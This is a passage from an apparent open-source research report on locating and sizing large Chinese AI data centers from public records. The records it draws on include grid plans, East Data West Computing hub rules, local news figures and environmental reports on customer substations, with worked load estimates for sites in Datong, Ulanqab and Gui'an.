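The plan's projects dated 2022–2025 include both firm ones and "reserve" ones, which the city might build if demand rose suddenly or other projects ran into trouble. The annex doesn't separate the two, so a substation it names may never be built. The plan also gives less detail on customer substations than on public ones. The annex can include projects that belong to customers, but a separate list of about 95 major developments often gives a site's supply as "customer station" (用户站), without a name or voltage, as it does for LG Display's screen factory.

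The plan budgets 37.6 billion yuan of grid company money for 2022–2025. It lists another 4.2 billion yuan expected from outside investors to supply power to "new infrastructure", a policy term for projects such as data centers, 5G networks and car chargers. Some of that money may have gone into substations that data center developers own.

### The grid company's own plan for one area

Guangzhou's plan covers a city and Inner Mongolia's covers a vast region, so the difference in detail doesn't prove that coastal governments are more open. Inland planners have the same kind of information. In 2020, Inner Mongolia Power wrote a transmission plan for Alxa, a large desert prefecture (*阿拉善地区“十四五”输电网规划*). A commercial coal-news site hosts a copy.

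The Alxa plan lists every 220-kilovolt substation in the prefecture, with the size of each transformer and whether the station is public or belongs to a customer. The larger of the two customer-owned stations supplies a chemical company, China Salt (中盐), and has five transformers with a combined capacity of 960 MVA. The company planned to add two more transformers of 240 MVA each in 2020, and the plan identifies the lines that would feed them. A computing site with three 180 MVA transformers could be listed in the same table.

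A single large site would also stand out in the totals. Alxa's peak load was 1,360 megawatts in 2019, and the planners expected 1,950 by 2025. A new 300-megawatt data center would have made up about half of that growth, so they could hardly have left it out of the forecast. Their sources include a table of major projects expected in the prefecture and a load study for all of western Inner Mongolia. These closed records are the most likely to contain customers' names.

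The company presumably has a similar plan for the area around Horinger, but an outsider can't count on finding a copy on a trade website. The Alxa plan also shows only what the company knew in 2020.

### Investment totals, company reports and local news

The grid companies mostly publish their spending as totals. State Grid plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan in fixed assets in 2026–2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). Data centers are one of many reasons to spend more, along with wind and solar power, electric cars and old equipment.

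A substation for one customer is far too small to noticeably affect the total for State Grid's five-year programme. Guangzhou's plan sets aside 8.1 billion yuan for the city's whole 220-kilovolt network over four years, including 20 new substations and 11 expansions. Even if all the money went to the new substations, they would cost an average of about 400 million yuan each, or one ten-thousandth of State Grid's total.

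State Grid and China Southern Power Grid also borrow on the bond market, so they publish financial reports and prospectuses for investors. These documents usually give the length of the company's lines, the capacity of its substations, its electricity sales and its largest construction projects. Long-distance lines costing tens of billions of yuan tend to dominate the project lists. Investors want to know whether the company can repay its debts, and the name of one new customer in Ningxia would do little to help them judge that.

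Local news is often more specific, because officials and grid companies like to publicize new construction. But a late 2025 report on 人民网 about State Grid's work in Ningxia mostly gives province-wide figures, such as the four 750-kilovolt substations added since 2021, which brought the total to 12. It describes the network largely as a way to collect wind and solar power and send it to other provinces.

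News reports can give the actual electricity load of a city's computing industry. China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026) reports that the city's cloud computing industry had a load of 313.5 megawatts in May 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Zhongwei is one of China's best-known data center cities, yet its whole industry was drawing about as much as a single site of the kind an outsider would look for. If one new site of that size opened there and the city kept publishing the figure, the increase would be obvious, but the figure wouldn't identify the site or show whether several smaller ones had opened instead.

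Another report on Zhongwei, from 环球网, gives the power supply in megawatts but the computing in racks and chips. Datang, a state-owned generator, is building 2,000 megawatts of wind and solar plants for the city's data center base. They are expected to generate 4.14 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 470 megawatts. That is about 50% more than the load in May 2026, so the developers probably expect the data centers to keep growing. The report also gives the growth in the number of racks across Ningxia and mentions a China Telecom cluster of 30,000 chips, which would need less than 50 megawatts if each chip drew as much power as an H100.

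### Data centers go up faster than substations

Even a detailed plan can omit a site if the developer decides to build after the planners have finished. Chinese data centers take about eight months to build and substations three to five years, according to the AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *China’s AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026). Guangzhou's plan puts the average time for a 220-kilovolt project at five to six years and the longest at 14, because land and line routes are hard to obtain.

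Five-year plans also come out late. The national power-system plan for 2026–2030 appeared about seven months into the period. For 2021–2025, Inner Mongolia's plan appeared more than a year in, and Guangzhou's almost two years in. If a developer decides in January 2027 to build a data center and finishes it in eight months, the site could run for more than three years before the next national plan begins, and longer before a city publishes its own.

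Such a fast project needs a grid connection that already exists or that the grid company can provide quickly. This is possible because Chinese planners try to build somewhat ahead of demand. Guangzhou aimed for a grid that could supply 31,000 megawatts in 2025, against a forecast peak demand of 24,800. The 6,200-megawatt margin equals about twenty 300-megawatt sites, although much of it is a reserve for breakdowns and is spread across the city. A developer who found enough spare capacity in one place would need only a customer substation and a short line, and the city's plan might show no new public substation.

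Where the grid is already full, a load of several hundred megawatts would have to wait for a new public substation, so the plan could reveal the site before the developer builds anything. For example, Guangzhou's entries for Bitan and Shenmiao name data centers for the period after 2025. Planned data center parks are the easiest to find this way. A company rushing to open a computing cluster, perhaps because it has just obtained a large batch of chips, is more likely to look for a place with spare capacity and would leave less of a trace in the plans.

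Grid planners are still working out how to deal with this mismatch. Experts at the industry forum that Caixin covered in May 2026 said China was in the early stages of coordinating computing demand with power supply. That may be why the national plans published soon afterwards set general tasks for computing but no figures.

### Changes between editions

Planners can add an urgent project before the next five-year plan. According to the Alxa plan, Inner Mongolia Power's rule is "five-year plan, three-year rolling, annual implementation", so the company can revise its project list between editions. Governments have similar but looser rules. Inner Mongolia's energy bureau promises rolling revisions "when appropriate", and Guangzhou's industry bureau promised to review its plan halfway through and update the projects. At national level, the NDRC and the NEA are responsible for monitoring both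 of the 2026–2030 plans, and they set annual targets under the energy-system plan.

A revised list would help outsiders by showing which projects the planners had not expected. A 220-kilovolt substation added near Zhongwei or Horinger in 2027, for example, would deserve a closer look. But the promises to revise the plans don't extend to publishing the revisions. Guangzhou's updated project list does not appear to be public. In Alxa, the grid company finished its plan for 2016–2020 in July 2015 and revised it in July 2018. The evidence for that revision is an entry in the next plan's list of sources.

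For a site that nobody expected when the last plan came out, the first public document is therefore more likely to be the approval of a particular line or substation. That approval may cite the revised plan that includes the project. If so, an outsider could learn that the planners had changed the list and request the revision from the government office that holds it, though the office might refuse.

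## The East Data West Computing hubs

Hundreds of local governments post approvals for power lines and substations, so an outsider needs some idea of where to look. The best official guide is East Data West Computing (东数西算), a national programme that steers large data centers toward eight regions called hubs and, within them, ten hub zones. Officials publish many figures about the programme, mostly on racks, computing speed and investment, but they seldom give a site's power in megawatts.

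### Eight hubs and ten zones

Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes how most of China's data centers grew up around its biggest cities, mainly in the east. Much of the cheap wind and solar power is in the north and west. In May 2021, the NDRC and three other central bodies published a plan to bring the data centers and power together, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), which named the eight hubs. The NDRC approved the four inland hubs in December 2021 and the other four in February 2022, when Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) reported that work had started on the whole project.

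The plan assigns the inland hubs (Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia) work that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup. The other hubs serve users who need a fast network, for example in telemedicine, according to China Daily (2022). AI training suits the inland hubs because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. But the plan allows a one-way delay of up to 20 milliseconds in all the hub zones, and data from Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, reaches Beijing in 2.1 milliseconds. A site's location therefore doesn't show whether it trains models or answers users' questions.

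The NDRC's approvals give each zone a "starting area" (起步区).

| Hub | Hub zone | Starting area |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Huailai and Zhangbei counties, Xuanhua district |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta demonstration area | Qingpu in Shanghai, Wujiang in Suzhou, Jiashan in Jiaxing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Jiujiang and Yijiang districts, Wuwei city |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Shaoguan High-tech Zone |
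| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu | Shuangliu and Pidu districts, Jianyang city |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Chongqing | Three development areas in the city |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Horinger New Area, Jining Big Data Industrial Park |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Gui'an Electronic Information Industrial Park |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Xifeng data industry area |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Cloud Base in Zhongwei Industrial Park |

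An outsider could start with a single industrial park in Zhongwei, but Zhangjiakou's starting area covers two whole counties and a district. The Horinger zone has two parts more than 100 kilometers apart. One is in Jining, the urban center of Ulanqab, so a document about the "Horinger" zone may concern a site in a different city.

The approvals also require average occupancy of at least 65 percent in each zone, and a PUE below 1.2 in the inland hubs or 1.25 in the others. A glossary from Beijing's city government defines occupancy as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. Occupancy doesn't measure how heavily the servers are used, and Zhao, Fan and Han report in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that some centers run at only 10 to 20 percent utilization for years. The PUE limit is more useful to outsiders, who can use it to estimate the most power a site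 should draw from the grid for a given computing load.

### Rules that steer new data centers

The 2021 plan directed large data centers to resource-rich areas only "in principle", and it told provinces outside the hubs to build at a moderate scale for local needs. The central government tightened this in July 2024 with an action plan for green data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024). Under the new plan, new large data centers should go first to the hub zones. Officials should in principle plan no more large data centers in a city where the existing ones have been open for at least a year and are less than half occupied.

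The action plan also set targets for the end of 2025. At least 60 percent of China's new computing capacity was to go to the hub regions. New data centers in the hubs were to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources and have a PUE of 1.2 or less. The deadline has passed, but *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still treats the renewable and PUE standards as requirements for new projects. Government opinions from 2023 on deepening the programme also remain in use, as part of the stated basis for *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for linking computing centers with targets for 2026 and 2028.

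Inner Mongolia has its own, stricter rule. Under *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), new data centers with 3,000 or more standard racks should in principle go in the Horinger zone. The region enforces this through informal direction from officials, known as "window guidance" (窗口指导). It also denies noncompliant projects its support policies, which include help with cheap electricity and, for the biggest AI centers, an allocation of new wind and solar capacity. The rule runs until June 2027. The published version ends with a note that the government has cut parts of the text, so there may be unpublished conditions.

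None of these rules bans building elsewhere, and a developer that doesn't need subsidies could ignore the incentives. Most developers would presumably want the incentives, though, so an outsider has a reason to search the zones first.

### Racks, petaflops and megawatts

Local governments like to count racks, the cabinets that hold servers, because the number is easy to add up. Many use a "standard rack" (标准机架) of 2.5 kilowatts. The *China Securities Journal* reported in 2022 that Qingyang's targets for 2023 and 2025 were in racks of that size. In Shanghai, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021) defines a standard rack as one with 6 kilowatts of computing equipment.

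The other common unit is the P, or petaFLOPS, which has no fixed conversion to racks. China Daily describes an AI center in Horinger with 672 racks and 20,000 P, and a data center that Datang was building in Ulanqab with 6,400 racks and 6,000 P. The Horinger center has about a tenth as many racks but more than three times the computing power.

Suppose that an outsider knew only that Datang's site would have 6,400 racks. The table shows four ways to estimate its load, including cooling.

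| Assumption | Power per rack | Site load |
|---|---|---|
| National average use in 2023 | 2.1 kW | 14 MW |
| 2.5 kW standard rack, PUE of 1.2 | 3 kW | 19 MW |
| Shanghai's 6 kW rack, PUE of 1.2 | 7.2 kW | 46 MW |
| Racks as dense as those in the Horinger center | 53 kW | 340 MW |

The first row comes from *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024) by 中国信息通信研究院, a government research body, which reports that 8.1 million standard racks used 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023. The last row multiplies the Horinger center's 20,000 P by ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.8 kilowatts per P for Nvidia's H200. The result would be too high if the operator measured the center's speed with less precise arithmetic, which inflates the number of P.

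The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a range that spans everything from a small data center to a very large computing load. The P figure resolves this uncertainty for Datang's site, because 6,000 P would take only about 11 to 18 megawatts at ChinaTalk's rates for Nvidia and Huawei hardware. An outsider who finds a rack count should therefore also look for a P figure and check whether the racks are "standard" racks or actual cabinets.

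Shanghai publishes more detail. A project list from 上海市经济信息化委 (2023) gives each site's developer, address, number of racks and design power in megawatts. The power figures add little to the rack counts, because many sites have 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts, which is exactly 6 kilowatts per rack. These sites are also far below 100 megawatts, and several are in Pudong and Minhang, outside the part of Shanghai that belongs to the hub zone.

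### Ulanqab's signed, approved and running capacity

Ulanqab, about 350 kilometers from Beijing, was known mainly for potatoes. It is now one of the largest data center areas in China, and Huawei, Apple and Alibaba all have sites there. WIRED reportedly counted about 100 sites built or under way in 2026, with 12.5 gigawatts planned. Far less appears to have been under construction, based on officials' figures.

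| Stage | Projects | Power for computers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with the city | 109 | Over 25 GW | Xinhua |
| Passed the city's review | 34 | 6.6 GW | *Inner Mongolia Daily* |
| Construction started | 30 of those 34 | Not published | *Inner Mongolia Daily* |
| Running | Not published | Roughly 1 GW | Estimate from electricity use and computing speed |

The city's total of signed projects has grown quickly, according to Xinhua's *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (2026). It was 84 at the end of 2025. In mid-August 2026, 每日经济新闻's *乌兰察布为何成AI算力新枢纽？* (2026) gave an official figure of 89, and by October the total was 109. In August, Jining district signed agreements with VNET, Chindata and another developer for more than 5 gigawatts, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (2026).

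These agreements are weak evidence that the data centers will be built. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the whole country to add 28 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, only slightly more than the 25 gigawatts in Ulanqab's agreements alone. Those 25 gigawatts would be more than half the peak load that planners forecast for the entire western Inner Mongolia grid in 2025. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that companies have secured about 10 gigawatts of projects in and around Ulanqab.

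WIRED's figure of 12.5 gigawatts may have been converted from a rack count. *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026), from an Inner Mongolian state news site, gives Ulanqab's signed total as more than 5 million standard racks, and 5 million racks at 2.5 kilowatts each come to exactly 12.5 gigawatts. Xinhua counts more than 7 million racks, which would come to 17.5 gigawatts at the same rate, but it reports more than 25 gigawatts. The figure of "about 100 sites" also matches the number of signed projects much better than the number under construction.

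The approved figure is firmer because the city's development and reform commission has reviewed each project. In November 2026, the *Inner Mongolia Daily* reported that the 34 projects had a total budget of 130.8 billion yuan, of which developers had spent 30.4 billion. The commission presumably has a list of each project's load, but the newspaper gives the load for only one. At that site, China Unicom is building three computing halls and a 110-kilovolt substation, with about 80 megawatts for the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, the site would draw about 96 megawatts, just below the threshold for a large computing load.

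Two estimates put the city's running load at around a gigawatt. Internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts, according to city statistics in Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The city's approved projects average roughly 4.5 kilowatts per P, and at that rate the 220,000 P running in November would need about 980 megawatts. The estimates cover different months, and only the first includes cooling.

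Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*, cites local authorities as reporting 720,000 racks built and 460,000 in operation. That is 64 percent occupancy, about what the NDRC requires. More than a third of the racks could therefore be filled without any new construction that an outsider might notice.

Capacity figures for a single campus also vary with the stage of development they describe. Envision, a wind turbine and energy company, opened a campus in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes the same campus as an 800-megawatt project that had delivered its first 120 megawatts. For another campus, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates,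 mostly from satellite images, that 221 megawatts of computing load are in operation, and projects 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, has not announced its plan for Ulanqab. The first sign was job advertisements for posts in the city, which CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported in April. Unnamed people later told Bloomberg that the data center would have a capacity of 1 gigawatt, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. *Science and Technology Daily* repeats the gigawatt scale and adds that the site will have at least 160,000 Chinese AI chips. If each chip drew as much power as an H100, 160,000 of them would need about 250 megawatts with cooling, so either the company plans many more chips or a gigawatt is a distant goal.

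Investment sums are even less reliable than rack counts for judging a site's size, because only some include the chips. The approved projects cost about 20 million yuan per megawatt on average. Epoch AI's estimate for the VNET campus, which includes the chips, is $8.4 billion, or around 260 million yuan per megawatt. A "6-billion-yuan computing center" could be a 300-megawatt site without chips or a fully equipped 23-megawatt site. Sinocities put planners' expected investment in the whole national programme at 400 billion yuan, while Zhang gives more than 700 billion for Ulanqab's signed projects alone.

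### Searching inside the hubs

The programme does narrow the search. By July 2026, the eight hubs had more than 80 percent of China's AI computing capacity, according to *什么是乌兰察布？* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu. New projects are also moving toward the inland zones. *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), in The Star, cites a finding by the research firm BloombergNEF that more than half of the planned capacity is now in the north and northwest. A map from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) shows the largest concentrations of data centers in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. An outsider with limited time could sensibly start with weekly checks of the local government websites of Ulanqab, Hohhot and Zhongwei.

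A 300-megawatt site would stand out less in Ulanqab than in Alxa, where it would have made up half of the expected growth in demand over six years. Ulanqab's 34 approved projects average 194 megawatts of computing load, or about 230 with cooling, so a site of that size would be only a little larger than average. The city's high-tech zone alone has 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 building workers, Zhang reports. Satellite images would show plenty of new halls and cooling equipment, but an analyst would still have to work out which substation feeds each site and who uses the site. A company name may not help much, since Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers, according to Caixin Global.

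The power network also causes confusion. Inner Mongolia's 2024 rule calls for building the grid somewhat ahead of the computing industry's needs, so a public substation in the Horinger zone may be meant for a whole park. An outsider who finds the substation in a plan would know that officials expect data centers, but not how many there will be or who will own them.

Crowding in the hub zones hardly affects whether an observer can tell that China is building large computing sites at all, but it makes counting every site much harder, because an undeclared one could sit among dozens of ordinary commercial data centers. A hub zone also gives such a site a plausible reason to be there, which a remote location would not.

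### Large sites outside the hubs

The 80 percent figure is also less reassuring than it sounds because it covers whole hubs, not just hub zones. The hubs span 14 of mainland China's 31 province-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. A site hundreds of kilometers from the nearest zone can count as part of a hub.

The remaining fifth could still include several large sites. China had 2.45 million P of AI computing in July 2026, so up to 490,000 P was outside the hubs. If that capacity used 4.5 kilowatts per P, like Ulanqab's approved projects, it would need about 2.2 gigawatts, as much as seven 300-megawatt sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report a much smaller chip count, which would reduce the estimate to about 340 megawatts, or roughly one such site. Some of the capacity must be in small data centers, but the figures don't show how much.

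The clearest case is Datong, a coal city in Shanxi, near Ulanqab but in a province with no hub. Its computing industry used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Zhao and colleagues. That averages about 685 megawatts, more than twice the load that Zhongwei reported for its cloud industry in May 2026. Chindata, whose main customer is TikTok's owner ByteDance, has built a massive data center near the city, according to Sinocities. Datong has the same cool climate as the inland zones and is close to Beijing, so developers had good commercial reasons to go there without the programme's help.

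In June 2026, the hub city of Chongqing published *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), which backs clusters of 10,000 or more chips in Xinjiang, outside the hubs, to supply the city with computing power. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw only about 16 megawatts, but the plan sets no upper limit. A search of only the ten zones would miss Xinjiang and Datong, so the list of places to watch should also include cities with cheap power, a cool climate and a good connection to a large market.

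## Environmental reports for customer substations

Environmental reports are the best public source for finding out how much electrical equipment a particular company is installing in a place like Datong or Ulanqab. A data center developer that builds its own high-voltage substation has to describe the transformers, lines and location in one of these reports, and the government publishes the description online. The capacity of the transformers sets an upper limit on the power the site can draw.

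### Why a data center has to file one

China's Environmental Impact Assessment Law requires developers to assess many kinds of project before they build. A national classification list, *建设项目环境影响评价分类管理名录*, sets the type of assessment. The 2021 edition, which a Datong developer still cited in March 2026, exempts power lines and substations below 100 kilovolts. Projects of 500 kilovolts and above need a full report (报告书), as do those of 330 kilovolts and above in environmentally sensitive areas. Other projects of 100 kilovolts or more need a "report form" (报告表), which is simpler in principle but can still be very long. Whoever builds the substation must have it assessed, whether that is a grid company or a customer.

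The lowest standard voltage above the threshold is 110 kilovolts, so almost any large computing load with its own substation should produce a report. A data center that takes power at 10 or 35 kilovolts from a neighboring public substation would not.

The assessment deals mainly with electromagnetic fields, noise and transformer oil leaks. A data center's main environmental report may leave some of this out. At Huawei's AZ3 site in Gui'an, the hub zone in Guizhou, the main report covered the substation's construction and operation but not its electromagnetic fields, so Huawei's cloud company needed a second report, 华为云 (2025). An outsider can look for both reports.

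The environment bureau that handles the project usually posts a report form for five working days when it accepts the application, and for another five before it approves it. Catching every report therefore requires checking at least once a week. But the files often stay online much longer. 华为云 (2024), the report for Huawei's A4 site in Gui'an, was still on the Guizhou environment department's website more than two years later.

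These reports appear on the websites of different levels of government. Datong's city bureau posts reports on its own site, while those for Gui'an and Ulanqab are on provincial-level sites, so a search of only one level would miss some.

### The Huoshanyun computing center in Datong

The Huoshanyun Taihang computing center in Guangling, a rural county in eastern Datong, already has two phases in operation. In March 2026, its owner completed an environmental report on a 220-kilovolt substation for an expansion. That document, 火山云 (2026), shows how much information one of these reports can contain.

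The environmental report gives the substation's position to a thousandth of an arcsecond, or about 3 centimeters, whereas public maps may be accurate only to 10 meters. It also lists coordinates for all 85 pylons on the new lines. An outsider could find the site on a satellite image in a minute.

The new substation will have three transformers of 150 MVA each, all indoors, and 72 outgoing circuits at 10 kilovolts. It will serve four two-storey data halls on 18 hectares of land. The substation and its lines will cost about 230 million yuan. Datong's administrative approval bureau approved the project on 5 September 2025, six months before the environmental report. The report gives a building period of 18 months, but its construction schedule runs for 24 months, from April 2026 to March 2028.

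The owner is Huoshanyun (Datong) Technology. "Huoshanyun" means "volcano cloud", which is close to the name of Volcano Engine (火山引擎), ByteDance's cloud business. The report doesn't mention ByteDance, so an outsider would have to confirm the link in public company records, using the registration code included in the report.

Other passages contain names to search for. Guangling's natural resources bureau warned the company not to conflict with the plan for a "green intelligent computing industrial park", which suggests that the county expects more data centers. The land contract identifies the site as the expansion phase of the "Datong Data Center", so a search for Huoshanyun would miss it.

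The report also describes the substation for phase two, just to the north, which also has three 150 MVA transformers, "two in use, one standby" (2用1备). Datong's environment bureau approved it on 7 May 2025, and it was running five months later, when technicians measured the electromagnetic fields around it on 13 October. Caixin's figure of three to five years for a substation evidently doesn't apply to customers that build on their own land, next to an existing grid. Other developers plan to build at similar speeds, taking six months at two of the sites below and nine at both of Huawei's. An outsider who reads a report on a customer substation may therefore have less than a year's warning before it starts running.

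### The lines behind the substation

Huoshanyun will connect the expansion in two steps. First, it will cut the existing line between its phase-two substation and a public substation at Huquan, and run both ends into the expansion's new substation. This will form a chain from Huquan through the expansion and phase two to another public substation at Shizhuang. Later, the company will build two circuits of 21.5 kilometers from Datong East, a planned 500-kilovolt station with two transformers of 1,000 MVA each. One circuit will go to the expansion and the other to phase two.

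The temporary arrangement probably limits the load. According to the report, the existing line to Huquan has one 400-square-millimeter conductor per phase, which can typically carry about 800 amperes, or 300 MVA. If the line to Shizhuang is similar and the grid company wants either line to be able to supply both substations alone, the substations together could draw only about 300 MVA, half their combined firm capacity. The expansion could therefore open on schedule but have to wait for Datong East before reaching full load.

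Datong East is a 500-kilovolt substation, which also brings the project to the attention of national planners. But the report calls it a "collection station" (汇集站), a term planners normally use for stations that gather wind and solar power, so Huoshanyun may be only one of the reasons for building it. The substation also has a spare 220-kilovolt connection for a future wind or solar plant.

### From transformer capacity to load

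The table converts the three transformers into an estimate of the power available for computers.

| Step | All three running | One out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer capacity | 450 MVA | 300 MVA |
| Site load at a power factor of 0.95 | 428 MW | 285 MW |
| Power for computers at a PUE of 1.2 | 356 MW | 238 MW |

The power factor of 0.95 is an assumption, a little above the required minimum of 0.90. It is reasonable because the substation will have four sets of capacitors for each transformer, which raise the power factor. The choice has little effect on the estimated load. With one transformer out of service, the site could draw 270 megawatts at a power factor of 0.90 and 300 megawatts at a power factor of 1.

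The number of transformers the company relies on to carry the load matters far more. The report doesn't make this clear for the expansion, but the phase-two substation, which has the same owner and equipment, keeps one transformer as a spare. Huoshanyun might instead run all three at two-thirds of their capacity, so that any two could take over if the third failed, but the maximum load would be the same. For a data center that has to keep running, 285 megawatts is a much better estimate than 428.

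The PUE of 1.2 is also an assumption, because the report doesn't give one. Huawei's design figure for AZ3 is 1.15, which would leave about 248 megawatts for computers at Huoshanyun. But PUE is usually an annual average, and cooling takes more power in summer. A careful operator would plan for hot afternoons, when a PUE of 1.35, for example, would leave only 211 of the 285 megawatts for computers.

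Even the lower site figure is an upper limit on power use, not a measurement of it. A transformer's rating is the power it can carry continuously without overheating. It can exceed that rating for a short time, but no operator would plan to run a data center that way. Developers choose from standard sizes, tend to round up, and buy transformers for the load they expect years later. If 64 percent of its racks were occupied, the rate in Ulanqab, and power use were proportional, Huoshanyun's expansion would draw about 180 megawatts.

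The number of outgoing circuits is of limited use for estimating load. The switchgear on each of the 72 circuits can carry 1,250 amperes, or about 22 MVA, so together the circuits could carry more than three times as much as the transformers. Data centers normally supply each group of servers through at least two circuits, so many of the circuits will be lightly loaded.

If the estimate of 285 megawatts is right, the expansion alone could add about 40 percent to the average load of Datong's computing industry in 2025. The two neighboring substations could supply about 570 megawatts while keeping one transformer in each as a spare. The report doesn't describe how phase one gets its power, so this may not be the total for the campus.

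### Envision's stated load

Most of these reports give no figure for load, so the figure for Envision's campus in Ulanqab is valuable. Envision put the campus's total load at about 480 megawatts, with 160 in a first phase that would open in 2026 and 320 in a second phase in 2027 (远景, 2025).

An outsider can use the stated load to test estimates based on transformer capacity. The first-phase substation starts with two 160 MVA transformers. At a power factor of 0.95, they could supply 304 megawatts together, or 152 with one out of service (the firm capacity). The stated load is 160 megawatts, so the estimate from firm capacity is only 5 percent too low, while the estimate from total capacity is almost twice the planned load. This is only one case, but it agrees with the "two in use, one standby" arrangement in Datong.

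The figures also show that a single substation may not supply a whole campus. Envision's substation has room for a third transformer, which would raise the firm load to 304 megawatts. Even with all three running, it could supply only 456 megawatts, less than the campus needs. The company must be planning another substation or a different source of power for part of the second phase. An estimate of the site's size based on this report alone would be too low.

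The stated load is also much lower than the 800 megawatts or 2 gigawatts in press reports. Envision may have enlarged the project after December 2025, or the press may be counting later phases that had no firm schedule. The environmental report is the better source for the load in 2026 and 2027, because the company had to use it to justify a specific piece of equipment.

### Five reports compared

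The comparison also includes two more Huawei sites and one in another part of Datong. 中云智谷's *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (2026) covers that last site, the third phase of the Zhonglian data center base in Yanggao county. All five substations connect at 220 kilovolts.

| Report | Owner and place | Date | Transformers at first | Transformers planned | Purpose in the report | Coordinates shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
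| 火山云 | Huoshanyun, Datong | March 2026 | 3 × 150 MVA | 3 × 150 MVA | Taihang computing center, phase-two expansion | Yes |
| 远景 | Envision, Ulanqab | December 2025 | 2 × 160 MVA | 3 × 160 MVA | "Zero-carbon" AI computing park, phase one | Yes |
| 中云智谷 | Zhongyun Zhigu, Datong | July 2026 | 3 × 180 MVA | 4 × 180 MVA | Zhonglian big data base, phase three | No |
| 华为云 | Huawei Cloud, Gui'an | March 2025 | 3 × 100 MVA | 8 × 100 MVA | Huawei Cloud data center, AZ3 site | Yes |
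| 华为云 | Huawei Cloud, Gui'an | March 2024 | 3 × 100 MVA | 8 × 100 MVA | Huawei Cloud data center, A4 site | Yes |

Every title makes the substation's purpose clear, so an outsider could find all five by searching the bureaus' websites for "220kV" together with "data center" (数据中心), "computing" (算力) or "big data" (大数据). Searching by the owner's name is less reliable. Someone looking for Zhonglian, for example, would have to know that the applicant is a company called Zhongyun Zhigu.

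The next table gives the site load that each substation could supply with one transformer out of service, at a power factor of 0.95.

| Site | With the first transformers | With all planned transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Huoshanyun expansion | 285 MW | 285 MW |
| Envision phase one | 152 MW | 304 MW |
| Zhonglian phase three | 342 MW | 513 MW |
| Huawei AZ3 | 190 MW | 665 MW |
| Huawei A4 | 190 MW | 665 MW |
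| Total | about 1,160 MW | about 2,430 MW |

All five would count as large computing loads from the start if they fill up. The total more than doubles between the two columns, mostly because of Huawei, so outside estimates need to specify the stage they refer to. Treating the final stage as the current load would put Huawei's two sites at 1,330 megawatts, when their first transformers can reliably supply only 380.

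### Expansions without a new report

During the review of the A4 report, one expert objected that Huawei was applying for three transformers but had predicted the noise from eight. The consultants replied that they had asked the government's radiation office, which allowed them to assess all eight. If the approval covers eight, Huawei can probably install the other five without another environmental report. That could raise the site's firm load from 190 to 665 megawatts.

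Satellite images might not show the change either. At AZ3, Huawei is constructing a single building for all eight transformers, with space left inside for the last five. Huoshanyun's transformers are also indoors. An analyst can count the transformers at Envision and Zhonglian from above because they stand in the open, but at the other sites new data halls would be the only visible sign of growth.

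Huawei's plans at least give outsiders an idea of its intentions. It has reserved space for five more transformers on two separate sites, which suggests that it expects to need a lot more power, even if it hasn't decided when.

### Annexes and reviewers' comments

Some of the best information is outside the main text, in the outside experts' comments and developer's replies that Guizhou's environment department posts. Consultants who want to satisfy a reviewer can be unusually frank. For AZ3, one expert asked for the grid company's opinion on the substation design. The consultants replied that Guizhou Power Grid was changing its review procedure and had not reviewed any such designs since February 2025. They added that the provincial grid company had already approved the connection plan, and that Huawei was paying for the substation and would use it only for its own projects.

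An outsider can learn from these few sentences how far the connection had progressed. The A4 report also lists the grid company's opinion on the preliminary design as an annex. Such opinions are usually not public, but an outsider can read one if a bureau posts the annexes in full. The opinion's title calls the station a "Huawei customer substation" (华为用户变), and "用户变" is another good search term.

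An environmental report can refer to other documents from the same project, so an outsider who misses one document has several chances to find another. Envision's environmental report gives a project code and the date of the government filing, 26 January 2025, almost a year earlier. It also states that the main report on the data center had passed expert review and was waiting for approval, and that construction of the substation could not start until that report was approved. It does not cover the new 220-kilovolt lines, so they should have their own report.

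### Blank coordinates and copied text

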